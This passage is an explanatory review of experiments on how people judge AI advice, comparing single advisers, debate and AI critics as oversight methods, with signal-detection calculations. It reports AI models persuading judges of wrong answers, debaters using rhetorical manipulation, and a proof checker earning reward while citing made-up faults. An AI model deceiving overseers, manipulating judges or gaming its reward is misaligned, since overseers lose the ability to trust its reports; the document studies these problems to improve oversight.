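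Suppose an AI says that 1,001 is prime. A judge with a truth bias would believe this whoever said it. A judge with automation bias believes it because a computer said it, and may ignore a colleague who suggests dividing by 7. A judge with confirmation bias tests 2, 3 and 5, which she expects not to divide 1,001, and becomes more confident. A judge who defers reasonably may also accept the answer if she cannot check it, but she changes her mind when she sees that 7 × 143 = 1,001.

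All four accept the answer at first, so acceptance alone is not evidence of bias. If the AI is right 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 that any given answer is right. A judge who wants to be right as often as possible should reject an answer only when the evidence against it outweighs those odds.

### Questioning an AI that is right 75% of the time

In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues report two experiments that put people in roughly this position. A shorter version of the paper appeared at the AAAI conference on AI in 2026.

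In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They guessed alone, questioned GPT-3.5, and then answered again. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the questions directly, it got three of each participant's four questions right. Participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

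Participants answered 55% of the questions correctly at first and 71% after the chat, which was still significantly below the 75% that GPT-3.5 scored alone. In a review of 106 experiments cited by Recchia and colleagues, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone also found that people working with an AI that was better than they were typically did worse than the AI by itself.

The average probability that participants gave to GPT-3.5's answer rose from 0.53 to 0.81. Recchia and colleagues measured such changes in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability *p* is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 0 at 50%, 1.1 at 75%, 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%. On this scale, evidence of a given strength moves a rational judge by the same amount wherever she starts. Participants moved from 0.12 to 1.45, a rise of 1.33. They moved by 1.51 when GPT-3.5's answer was right and by 0.80 when it was wrong, so they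 had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Participants reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where GPT-3.5's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, GPT-3.5 itself had argued for the right answer during the chat. In another 40, participants got it to contradict itself, worked out the right answer from its replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that was consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

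These figures imply that participants accepted about 82% of the right answers and up to 62% of the wrong ones, which gives a *d'* of about 0.60 and a criterion of −0.62, a clear bias towards acceptance. But because participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones and the adviser was right 75% of the time, a criterion of about −1.8 would have maximised their accuracy. By that standard, they trusted GPT-3.5 too little. Their criterion would have been ideal if accepting a wrong answer were twice as harmful as rejecting a right one.

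### Reading arguments for both answers first

Half of the participants read two arguments by GPT-3.5, one for each answer, before they questioned it. They then moved towards its answer by 1.07 in log-odds, while the other half moved by 1.60. Starting from 53%, the first shift ends at 77% and the second at 85%.

People who read both arguments were more accurate when GPT-3.5 was wrong, although Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison. Overall, people who read both were 73% accurate, against 69% for the others, but the difference was not significant. Only a quarter of GPT-3.5's answers were wrong, so even a real benefit on those would have been hard to detect in the overall score.

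Their Brier scores were worse, at 0.376 compared with 0.329. A Brier score is the average squared gap between the probabilities people state and what turns out to be true, so lower is better. Recchia and colleagues attribute the difference to the other group's greater confidence in GPT-3.5's answers, which were mostly right. That cannot be the whole explanation, because if everyone had given every answer the same probability, 77% would have scored slightly better than 85%, since 75% of the answers were right. How people's confidence varied from question to question must also have mattered.

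The experiment also offered half of the participants a £6 bonus, which had no significant effect. Participants would earn it if an AI that imitated their way of questioning became at least ten percentage points more accurate on other questions, and none did. Because the bonus did not reward participants for answering correctly, the result is weak evidence about whether paying judges for accuracy would help.

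### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

For the second experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, participants stated a probability, read an answer by GPT-4 that was again right 75% of the time, and stated a new probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a final probability. Half also received a list of questions that GPT-4 suggested they look into.

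The suggestions did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without. Experts thought that only 39% of the suggestions for the wrongly answered questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

More worryingly, researching GPT-4's answers made participants more confident in them on average, even when the answers were wrong. This happened even among the 39 people in a second wave, who earned $15 for each right answer. Many participants treated finding no evidence against an answer as support for it. Recchia and colleagues quote one who had found nothing to dispute a wrong answer: "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

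Searching for errors and finding none is some evidence that the AI's answer is right. Suppose a judge starts out 75% confident in each answer, and her research exposes half of the wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. If she finds nothing wrong, the odds that the answer is right double from 3:1 to 6:1, and her confidence should rise to 86%. Her average confidence in wrong answers should fall to 43%, because it drops to zero for the half she exposes. If her research exposes only one wrong answer in ten, finding nothing should raise her confidence to just 77%, and her average confidence in wrong answers should fall to 69%.

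In general, a judge who correctly weighs what she finds will become less confident in wrong answers on average, even if she searches poorly. The participants became more confident in them, so they probably gave their findings too much weight. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias and suggest that support for any of GPT-4's claims made people surer of its conclusion. But people who merely overrated their ability to find errors would behave in much the same way. The result also rests on only twelve wrong answers, and the web may be misleading on some of those subjects.

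Ten other people researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers, and they too were right 73% of the time. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the answers, but two others scored 50% and 58%. The group is too small for more than a rough comparison, but there is no sign that GPT-4's answers improved the final verdicts.

A judge's trust in an AI may depend on which parts of its work the judge sees. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave people an AI assistant for checking facts. The assistant made them more accurate, but they relied on it too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing only the search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust.

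### An earlier success that may not last

Recchia and colleagues were following up a more hopeful result from 2022, when Sam Bowman and colleagues found that people who chatted with a language model answered hard questions more accurately than the model alone or people without it. Bowman's group suggested that cross-examining the model had helped.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. In a replication with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. The researchers suspect that many participants answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model.

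That strategy can score higher than either partner alone without anyone judging an argument. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions, and the model is right 70% of the time, whether or not she knows the answer. Together they score 30% + 0.7 × 70% = 79%. If a later model is right 98% of the time, they score 98.6%, so she adds only 0.6 percentage points and catches none of the model's mistakes on questions she could not answer herself.

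The link between long chats and wrong answers is only suggestive, because people may ask more about harder questions. It also did not appear on QuALITY, a test about long stories that participants had no time to read in full. Participants could seldom have already known the answers on that test, so the strategy cannot easily explain why the chats helped there.

### Advisers that argue for the wrong answer

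The AIs in Recchia's experiments were usually right. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues instead tested persuaders who had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, as in consultancy. The latest version of their study is *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2026), by Liu, Salvi and colleagues. Participants took a ten-question quiz and earned money for right answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid to persuade them. Those with a partner knew it might be a human or an AI and might not be helpful. A follow-up used DeepSeek v3.

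The first row of the table shows Recchia's first experiment for comparison.

| Adviser | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | *d'* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (right 75% of the time) | 82% | up to 62% | 0.60 | −0.62 |
| Human persuader | 85% | 35% | 1.42 | −0.33 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89% | 46% | 1.31 | −0.55 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 92% | 35% | 1.79 | −0.50 |

Claude was significantly more persuasive than people whether it argued for the right or the wrong answer, and especially for the wrong one. Quiz takers who worked alone got 70% right. Claude raised accuracy by 12 points from that baseline when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15 points when it argued for the wrong one. DeepSeek faced a different mix of questions. On the kinds of question that both DeepSeek and human persuaders faced, people accepted 35% of DeepSeek's wrong answers and 28% of the human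 persuaders' wrong answers.

The persuaders were wrong half the time, so if both kinds of error were equally bad, the best criterion was zero, meaning no bias towards accepting or rejecting. The quiz takers leaned towards acceptance, and on average Claude's arguments did not make them more accurate. But the quiz takers could not have known at the start how often their partner would mislead them.

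Quiz takers got better at rejecting Claude's wrong answers as they went. The share they accepted fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while their acceptance of its right answers did not reliably change. After a quiz taker had seen through one of Claude's wrong arguments, acceptance of its later answers was 60%, compared with 73% otherwise. There was no such difference after quiz takers saw through a human persuader.

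*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of learning with GPT-4.5. In the first experiment, 123 students discussed four questions with it and learned the right answer after each one. GPT-4.5 argued for the right answer every time with some students and for the wrong answer every time with others. It then disagreed with them on a fifth question, about which they were unsure. It persuaded 95% of the students for whom it had been right and 61% of those for whom it had been wrong.

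The students used the adviser's record, but not enough. Someone who began with no idea how reliable the adviser was and then saw it fail all four times should put its chance of being right next time at about one in six. On a two-choice question, she should then pick the answer it didn't recommend, unless its new argument is very convincing. Some of the 61% would have switched anyway because they were unsure. Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% of students would have changed their answers by chance.

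When participants in a later experiment received no feedback, GPT-4.5's track record did not help them. An assistant that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and one that had always been right persuaded them 38% of the time.

### A leaning, or sensible trust?

Many studies test for over-reliance by comparing cases where the AI is right with cases where it is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) did this with 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. One form of AI help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right and by a non-significant 5.3 points when it was wrong. Any judge who often follows an AI will gain more where it is right, even if the judge has weighed its record sensibly.

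In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tried to rule out sensible trust as the reason for deference by using an AI that was almost always wrong. They asked 3,132 people about visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. With neither AI advice nor payment for accuracy, people declined to answer 17% to 44% of the questions, depending on the experiment. With AI advice, they declined at most 6%. Correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2%, while average confidence in one of the experiments rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

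Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people could not have been delegating sensibly, because the tool was unreliable. But the participants did not know that it was. Someone who has found chatbots right about most things could reasonably expect one to know the colour of a turtle. The fall in correct answers is better evidence of bias, because it means some people gave up answers they would otherwise have got right. It is still not conclusive, because a person who is 40% sure of her own answer should switch to one she believes is 75% likely to be right.

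To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary the AI's reliability and tell judges what it is. They could give three groups the same two-choice questions and the same style of argument, and truthfully tell the first group that the AI is right 75% of the time, the second 50%, and the third 25%. Judges who know nothing about the subject but trust sensibly would follow the AI in the first group, have no preference in the second, and choose the opposite answer in the third. Judges with a fixed leaning toward agreement would accept too many of the AI's answers in the second and third groups.

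## Two opposing arguments: what debate cancels and what it leaves

A judge with only one adviser can go wrong by believing what she is told. In a debate she cannot believe both sides, so she has to decide which is better supported. If credulity makes her overrate both arguments equally, it should not affect her choice.

### Why an equal leaning cancels

Suppose credulity adds an amount *b* to the apparent support of any argument the judge reads. Each impression also contains a random error, *e*₁ for the argument for the true answer and *e*₂ for the argument for the false one. Sensitivity *d'* is the average difference between the two arguments, so the true side's lead is

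$$(d' + b + e_1) - (b + e_2) = d' + e_1 - e_2$$

The *b* has dropped out. The judge picks the true answer whenever this lead is above zero. If the two errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, their difference has a standard deviation of √2, so

$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

The function Φ reverses *z*, turning a distance back into a proportion. Ines, the judge in the earlier example, had a *d'* of 1.28 and leaned towards acceptance. The table shows how she would do if half of the single arguments were sound.

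| What Ines reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One argument, with her usual leaning | 70% |
| One argument, with no leaning | 74% |
| Two opposing arguments, with the same leaning towards both | 82% |
| Two opposing arguments, with an extra 0.5 for the false side | 71% |

Debate raises the judge's accuracy by 12 points, but only four of them come from removing her leaning. The other eight come from the additional evidence in the second argument.

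The last row shows the effect of an unequal leaning. If something such as better prose or a conclusion she already believes adds 0.5 to the false side alone, she loses nearly everything she gained. If the same 0.5 went to each side equally often, she would still be right 80% of the time, so an unequal leaning does much more damage when it tends to favour the false side.

The calculation also assumes that her two errors are independent. If she misunderstands the question, that may make the false argument look better to her and the true one worse. In the extreme case, the two errors are always equal and opposite, so the second argument adds no information and she is right 74% of the time. An error that affects both arguments alike, such as one caused by a generous mood, cancels out as credulity does.

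Finally, the formula treats each argument as equally informative whether the judge reads it alone or in a debate. This leaves out rebuttals, which are a major reason to hold a debate. A good rebuttal can make a flaw easier to see, but one that muddles the issue can hide it.

### Debates about stories the judge has not read

In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues reported the first results, in which debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard questions from QuALITY, the test about long stories.

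Longer debates did better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), 19 people, 12 of them undergraduates from New York University's debate team, debated and judged such questions. The debaters could read the story and quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could not read the story, but could question the debaters and chose when to stop. In consultancy, the one adviser had twice as much space as each debater, so judges had about the same amount to read per round in either set-up.

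Judges were right in 84% of human debates and 74% of human consultancies, a difference that was barely statistically significant. They also needed fewer rounds in debates, averaging 2.7 compared with 4.0 in consultancies. When GPT-4 played the debaters and consultants, debate had no benefit, and judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. One reason is that GPT-4 was less convincing when it argued for the wrong answer, misleading the judge in 13% of such consultancies compared with 40% for human consultants.

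The mistakes suggest that credulity was only part of the problem. In 52% of the human consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant. An opponent in a debate can supply that evidence, but may not. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had left out something important, in 38% the judge had overlooked a clear argument, and in 29% the dishonest debater had exploited a false intuition of the judge's. (One mistake could have several causes.) Debate does not cancel a false intuition, because the intuition favours one side.

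Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that debate between AIs clearly helped human judges. They used GPT-4-Turbo, a model now long out of date, and had another copy pick the most persuasive of 16 drafts of each argument. The judges, whom the researchers had trained and selected, were wrong in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. People who saw only the question and the two answers were wrong 40% of the time. Letting the judges question the debaters did not change their accuracy.

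As in the earlier study, judges in consultancy most often erred by failing to draw key quotes out of a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues also point out that their debaters could show the judge verified quotations. Without these, the debater on the false side could invent a different story, and a judge who had never seen the text could not tell. The results therefore apply best to subjects in which debaters can point to evidence the judge can trust.

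Kenton and colleagues used AI models as judges and found that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone unless the debaters had information the judge lacked. Debate could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters.

### Judges who already have strong views

QuALITY judges start with no opinion because they know nothing about the story. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) was about COVID-19, a subject on which people already had plenty of opinions. The researchers recruited 34 Americans with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, and asked them whether specific claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the consultants and debaters, citing references. Participants answered before and after each session, and the researchers analysed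 448 consultancy sessions and 448 debate sessions.

Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in consultancy. The benefit was uneven.

| | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Judges with mainstream views | 56% | 71% |
| Sceptical judges | 64% | 69% |
| All judges | 60% | 70% |

The five-point difference among sceptics was not significant, and neither was the difference in how much the two groups benefited. But the pattern is what one would expect if debate helps credulous judges most. In Rahman and colleagues' results, mainstream judges accepted 71% of the false answers that consultants argued for, compared with 53% for sceptics. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct initial answer, 60% of mainstream judges gave it up, compared with 39% of sceptics. Holding the accepted view of COVID-19 in general evidently did little to protect judges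 from a bad argument about a particular claim.

Judges' stated confidence was also more accurate after debate, with a Brier score of 0.231 compared with 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancy.

### Does the formula predict the results?

Consultancy results can roughly test the cancellation argument. The rates at which judges accepted consultants' true and false answers give a *d'*, and the formula uses this value to predict how often judges should be right in a debate.

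| Study and advisers | True answers accepted | False answers accepted | *d'* | *c* | Predicted accuracy in debate | Actual accuracy in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, people | about 88% | 40% | 1.43 | −0.46 | 84% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | 74% | 13% | 1.77 | 0.24 | 89% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues, GPT-4o | 84% | 63% | 0.67 | −0.66 | 68% | 70% |

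(The 88% assumes that half of the human consultancies were honest.) In Khan and colleagues' study, accuracy in consultancy was 78%, which implies a predicted accuracy of at least 86% in debate. Judges were right in 88% of debates.

The formula works well in three of the four cases. It fails for GPT-4 in the 2023 study, where judges tended to reject what the consultant told them. They may have learned more from watching GPT-4 struggle to defend a wrong answer under questioning than from a debate in which it had half the space and often repeated itself. Judges also rated GPT-4 as much worse than people at answering its opponent's points. With only 76 consultancies and 87 debates, chance may also explain part of the gap.

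The successes are encouraging, but they do not show that the formula describes what happened in the judges' minds. Good rebuttals could have raised the judges' skill while shorter arguments lowered it, leaving the total unchanged. A proper test would require showing some judges single arguments and others the same arguments in pairs, without rebuttals.

If the formula is roughly right, most of the benefit of debate comes from hearing the other side rather than from cancelling credulity. Judges with the same *d'* and no leaning would have scored 76% instead of 74% in the human consultancies, and 63% instead of 60% in the COVID-19 ones. The predicted scores with debate are 84% and 68%.

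Debate changes which errors judges make. In the COVID-19 study, judges accepted 63% of the false answers that consultants argued for, but false answers won only 30% of debates. The share of true answers that judges rejected rose from 16% with consultants to 30% in debates. This is a good trade-off if accepting a false answer is the worse mistake, as it often is in a safety check. But debate limits how strict a judge can be, because she must pick a side unless the rules let her decline, whereas in a yes-or-no task she can reject weak arguments on both sides.

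### Correcting a mistaken first answer

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate without a hidden text. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten technologies, such as quantum computers and supersonic aircraft. The statements in one pair disagreed about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them and then lost interest. No outside expert checked the statements.

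Participants first said whether they thought the technology existed. The researchers kept roughly equal numbers of people who were right and wrong, so that they could see both corrections and new mistakes. Each participant then chose between two specific statements, took part in a consultancy or read a debate, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote all the arguments. In debates, both sides wrote each round at the same time, in up to 100 words, and neither knew what the judge believed.

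| | Consultancy (80 people) | Debate (92 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 51.3% | 41.3% |
| Right after | 48.8% | 57.6% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 20.0% | 20.7% |
| Changed from right to wrong | 22.5% | 4.3% |
| Average confidence before | 57% | 58% |
| Average confidence after | 73% | 68% |

Debate brought a significant improvement and consultancy brought none. The two set-ups corrected wrong answers equally often, but debate did better because so few people abandoned a right answer. This fits the cancellation argument. A judge who starts with the right answer may be persuaded to switch if she hears only an advocate for the wrong one, but in a debate she also hears her own side defended. Consultancy still raised people's confidence more than debate did.

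However, the debate group started ten points lower. If everyone in it had answered by tossing a coin after reading, its accuracy would still have risen from 41% to about 50%. Its final 57.6% is not reliably above chance, and the nine-point lead over consultancy could easily be luck in groups of this size. The judges abandoned only about one in ten of their right answers, which is better evidence that the debates helped, since coin-tossers would have abandoned half.

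After the debate, Carro and colleagues also asked 89 other people about a different statement on the same technology. These people were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as those who answered the debated question, but again this was not reliably above chance.

People's general beliefs still affected their judgments after a debate. Among those who started out right about whether the technology existed, 70% chose the true statement after a debate, compared with 44% of those who started out wrong. The second group had improved from 20% but still did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Both debaters had instructions to argue in line with a general view of the technology, so the false side's argument fitted what this group already thought.

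### When one debater uses rhetorical tricks

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of an unequal advantage. AI models debated who was guilty in four detective stories with known culprits. One side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each debate had six speeches, and both sides had to stick to the facts of the story. The judges had not read the stories.

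The researchers then rewrote one side's later speeches to exploit a known weakness in human judgment. Some versions kept returning to the facts the speaker had presented first, some were needlessly long, some used technical-sounding language, and some relied on faulty reasoning. The manipulated side accused the culprit in half of the debates and the innocent suspect in the other half. Four unmanipulated debates brought the total to 68. The analysis covered 369 people, each of whom judged one debate and earned a 50-cent bonus for a right answer.

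| | People | Chose the first speaker's suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side manipulated | 72 | 70.8% |
| First speaker manipulated | 148 | 66.9% |
| Second speaker manipulated | 149 | 49.7% |

People chose the first speaker's suspect 17 points more often when the manipulation was on that speaker's side than when it was on the other side. The average shift towards the manipulated side was half that difference, 8.6 points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points. None was statistically significant on its own, and the study was too small to show which technique works best.

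Compared with unmanipulated debates, however, manipulation seemed to help the second speaker a great deal and the first speaker not at all. Perhaps the first speaker already had an advantage and could gain little more, or perhaps the 72 people who judged unmanipulated debates happened to favour the first speaker unusually often. Under a statistical model in which manipulation helps both speakers equally, the estimated figure for unmanipulated debates was 61%, ten points below the observed figure.

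Overall accuracy was about 52% with or without manipulation because the researchers applied it equally to both sides. The figures imply that judges were right about 60% of the time when the true side used manipulation and 43% when the false side did. A debater who uses such techniques mainly to defend false answers would therefore make judges less accurate.

### Few judges noticed, and noticing did not make them more accurate

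After giving their verdicts, participants said whether either side had seemed biased in its style or reasoning. Of those who read a manipulated debate, 55% reported some bias, compared with 49% of those who read an unmanipulated one. Only 30% identified the manipulated side, and 11% also identified the technique.

People who identified the manipulated side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the manipulation may have made them discount the argument. But people were asked which side had been manipulated after they gave their verdict, so they may also have been more willing to find fault with the side they had just rejected.

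Either way, the judges were no more accurate, at 52% compared with 51%. This is not surprising, because marking down the manipulated side creates as many mistakes as it corrects if that side is right half the time. A judge needs to notice that a step in the argument fails, not just that the speaker is using tricks. People who said they were familiar with the technique resisted it no better, and those who felt most confident in their verdict were right less than half the time.

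Among the 242 people whose explanations Liu and colleagues analysed, those who relied mainly on physical evidence reached the right verdict 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. The gap varied by story. In one about a stolen necklace, marks in a carpet pointed to the thief, and 85% of the people who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 25% of the others. In another about a missing footballer, people who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the others. Relying on physical evidence seems to help when the decisive clue is physical. It did not protect people from manipulation, as those who relied on it chose the manipulated side 69% of the time.

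### Who speaks first

Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the unmanipulated debates, the figures were 75% and 32%. If order alone caused these differences, it would matter more than the manipulation did.

The true side spoke first in two of Liu and colleagues' four stories and second in the other two, and the order within each story never changed. They present speaking order as free of confounding because of this even split, but the stories in which the true side spoke first may have been easier for people to solve.

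The verdicts of the six AI models that the researchers used to screen the debates are weak evidence that this is not the whole explanation. On the unmanipulated debates, the models were right 5 times out of 12 when the true side spoke first and 8 times out of 12 when it spoke second, so the second pair of stories was not obviously harder. But the models chose the second speaker more often than the first, so they may have had an order bias. An earlier experiment by Carro and colleagues also found a bias towards the second speaker, which is why they had both debaters write at once in the 2026 study. The direction of the effect may well depend on the judge and the format. Researchers could settle this for these stories by running every debate in both orders.

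### How far the manipulation result carries over

The researchers kept a manipulated debate only if at least one of the six AI models changed its verdict towards the manipulated side and none changed the other way. They rewrote the debates that failed this test, so the average effect of a first attempt at manipulation is probably smaller than 8.6 points. But rewarding debaters for winning also selects for arguments that sway judges, so the screened debates may be closer than first attempts to what a trained debater would produce.

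A bigger limitation is that the opponent could not object to the manipulation. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches and left the other side's unchanged, and the unchanged rebuttals addressed the argument's planned content, not its wording. In a real debate, an opponent could point out that a long speech adds nothing or that a conclusion does not follow. The experiment measured the effect of unchallenged manipulation, so it leaves open how well debate works as a defence.

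The task was also unusually hard. For each story, the researchers picked the innocent suspect whom readers on a mystery website had found most suspicious. This may be why judges did no better than chance even without manipulation, whereas judges in the QuALITY debates were right 84% to 88% of the time, though those judges also had verified quotations and more practice. Because there was no consultancy group, we cannot tell from the study whether the same techniques would have moved judges more if they had read only one side.

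### What several advantages would do together

We can put these results on the same scale as the 0.5 in Ines's example. For the judge's beliefs and for speaking order, we take accuracy when the factor favours the true side and accuracy when it favours the false side, convert both to *z*, and multiply half the difference by √2. This gives the advantage in standard deviations. For manipulation, we do the same calculation with the choices that the researchers' statistical model implies. The last column shows how often Ines would be right if the advantage went to the false side.

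| Source of the advantage | Size | Ines's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 82% |
| Manipulated speeches (Liu and colleagues) | 0.32 | 75% |
| Speaking first (Liu and colleagues) | 0.40 | 73% |
| The judge's general belief (Carro and colleagues) | 0.47 | 72% |
| All three | 1.19 | 53% |

These figures are rough. The figure for speaking first may partly reflect the choice of stories, and people who were right about a technology in general may also have known more of the details. The last row assumes that the advantages add up. Even so, the figures suggest that three moderate advantages combined could leave a fairly skilled judge doing little better than guessing. If each advantage went to either side at random, independently of the others, she would still be right 79% of the time.

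Speaking order is easier to deal with than manipulation or judges' existing beliefs, because organisers can have debaters write simultaneously or run each debate twice with the order reversed. Manipulation would cancel if both debaters used it equally well, but the one defending a false answer has fewer good arguments to use instead. Judges' beliefs are the hardest to deal with, because a widespread misconception gives the false side an advantage with most judges, and adding more judges from the same population would not remove that advantage.

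## AI criticism: when credulity turns into wrongful rejection

Each answer in a debate has an advocate, but in critique an AI attacks an answer and often nobody defends it. A judge who believes the attacks too readily will reject sound answers, so credulity lowers both *h* and *f* here, whereas it raises both in consultancy.

Suppose Ines accepts 90% of sound arguments and 50% of unsound ones when judging alone, and then gets help from an AI critic. Whenever the critic reports a fault, real or not, she has an 80% chance of believing it and rejecting the argument. Otherwise she judges as she would alone. An accurate critic reports a real fault in 60% of unsound arguments and no fault in any other argument. A second critic reports the same faults but also reports a made-up fault in half of the remaining arguments.

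| | *h* | *f* | *d'* | *c* | Accuracy, 50% sound | Accuracy, 95% sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 90% | 50% | 1.28 | −0.64 | 70% | 88% |
| Accurate critic | 90% | 26% | 1.92 | −0.32 | 82% | 89% |
| Critic that also invents faults | 54% | 18% | 1.02 | 0.41 | 68% | 55% |

With the second critic, Ines leans towards rejection and turns down 46% of the sound arguments. The damage is greatest when most arguments are sound. If 95% are, this critic makes 515 criticisms per 1,000 arguments, and only 30 are correct.

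The second critic also gives the lowest *f*, because Ines rejects some unsound arguments for faults they do not have. A test that used only unsound arguments would therefore rank this critic first.

### Early critics found more faults and invented more

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked people to find faults in summaries of short texts. Some summaries contained a flaw the writer had deliberately hidden. People who saw up to eight AI criticisms found this flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for people without help.

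The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the criticisms valid when people had help and 73% when they did not. People with help also made more criticisms, so these figures imply that the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 per summary without help to 0.39 with it.

People who had help from AI criticisms also criticised 78% of AI-written summaries, compared with 54% without that help, and the average rating they gave fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Either sharper judgment or greater credulity could explain these changes. Saunders and colleagues recognised this ambiguity and used the summaries with hidden flaws to resolve it, but those summaries were all unsound, so the check could not show how often people wrongly faulted sound ones. The AI criticisms could have led them to do so, because the model had to produce criticisms even of a perfect summary.

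In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI compared AI and human critics of computer code. Their AI critic, CriticGPT, caught many more planted bugs than paid reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. On naturally occurring bugs, people preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But the AI critics invented bugs and made trivial complaints much more often than people did. Reviewers who worked with CriticGPT fell between the two. Critics that made more claims caught more real bugs but also raised more false alarms.

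The researchers then ran a critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, reviewers read the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases said the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. McAleese and colleagues treat the critic's findings as real errors, and many probably were, but a reviewer who believed an invented problem would also have lowered the rating. The two figures are also not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had objected to.

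Competition programming allowed a firmer test because automatic checks show which programs work. Reviewers saw one working and one faulty program, with a critique of each, and had 20 minutes to pick the working one without running any code. An early AI critic did not significantly help them, apparently because it could not find the bugs either.

### The right verdict for the wrong reason

If a judge rejects a faulty proof because of an invented fault, her verdict is right, but the same habit will make her reject sound proofs. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presents five datasets that help researchers detect such rejections. They contain correct and flawed solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and the constructed language Lojban. For most of the flawed solutions, experts have recorded what the error is or where it occurs. One subset contains arguments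 that reach the right verdict about a program but misidentify its bug.

*FindTheFlaws* tested AI models as critics but did not test people who received their critiques. Its extended 2025 version reports that the leading models of the time matched or beat conservative estimates of expert performance on most of the datasets. It also notes that an error's location can be ambiguous even to someone who has both the correct and the flawed solution. A critic that names a different step from the expert's may therefore still have found a real error.

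Training can encourage AI critics to invent faults. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) reports that its AI proof checker could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score, even if the faults it cited were made up. The paper adds a second AI checker to test whether the cited faults exist.

### A critic that knows more than the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measured how critics affect both kinds of error, but with AI models as judges. One model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argued for its solution. The same model, in a separate role as critic, agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged the solution. The setup without a critic is called open consultancy. The table converts the paper's error counts to approximate values of *h* and *f*.

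| Critic and judge | *h* without critic | *h* with critic | *f* without critic | *f* with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 99% | 100% | 49% | 22% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 96% | 99% | 70% | 47% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 95% | 95% | 61% | 33% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 93% | 95% | 42% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 84% | 88% | 38% | 43% |

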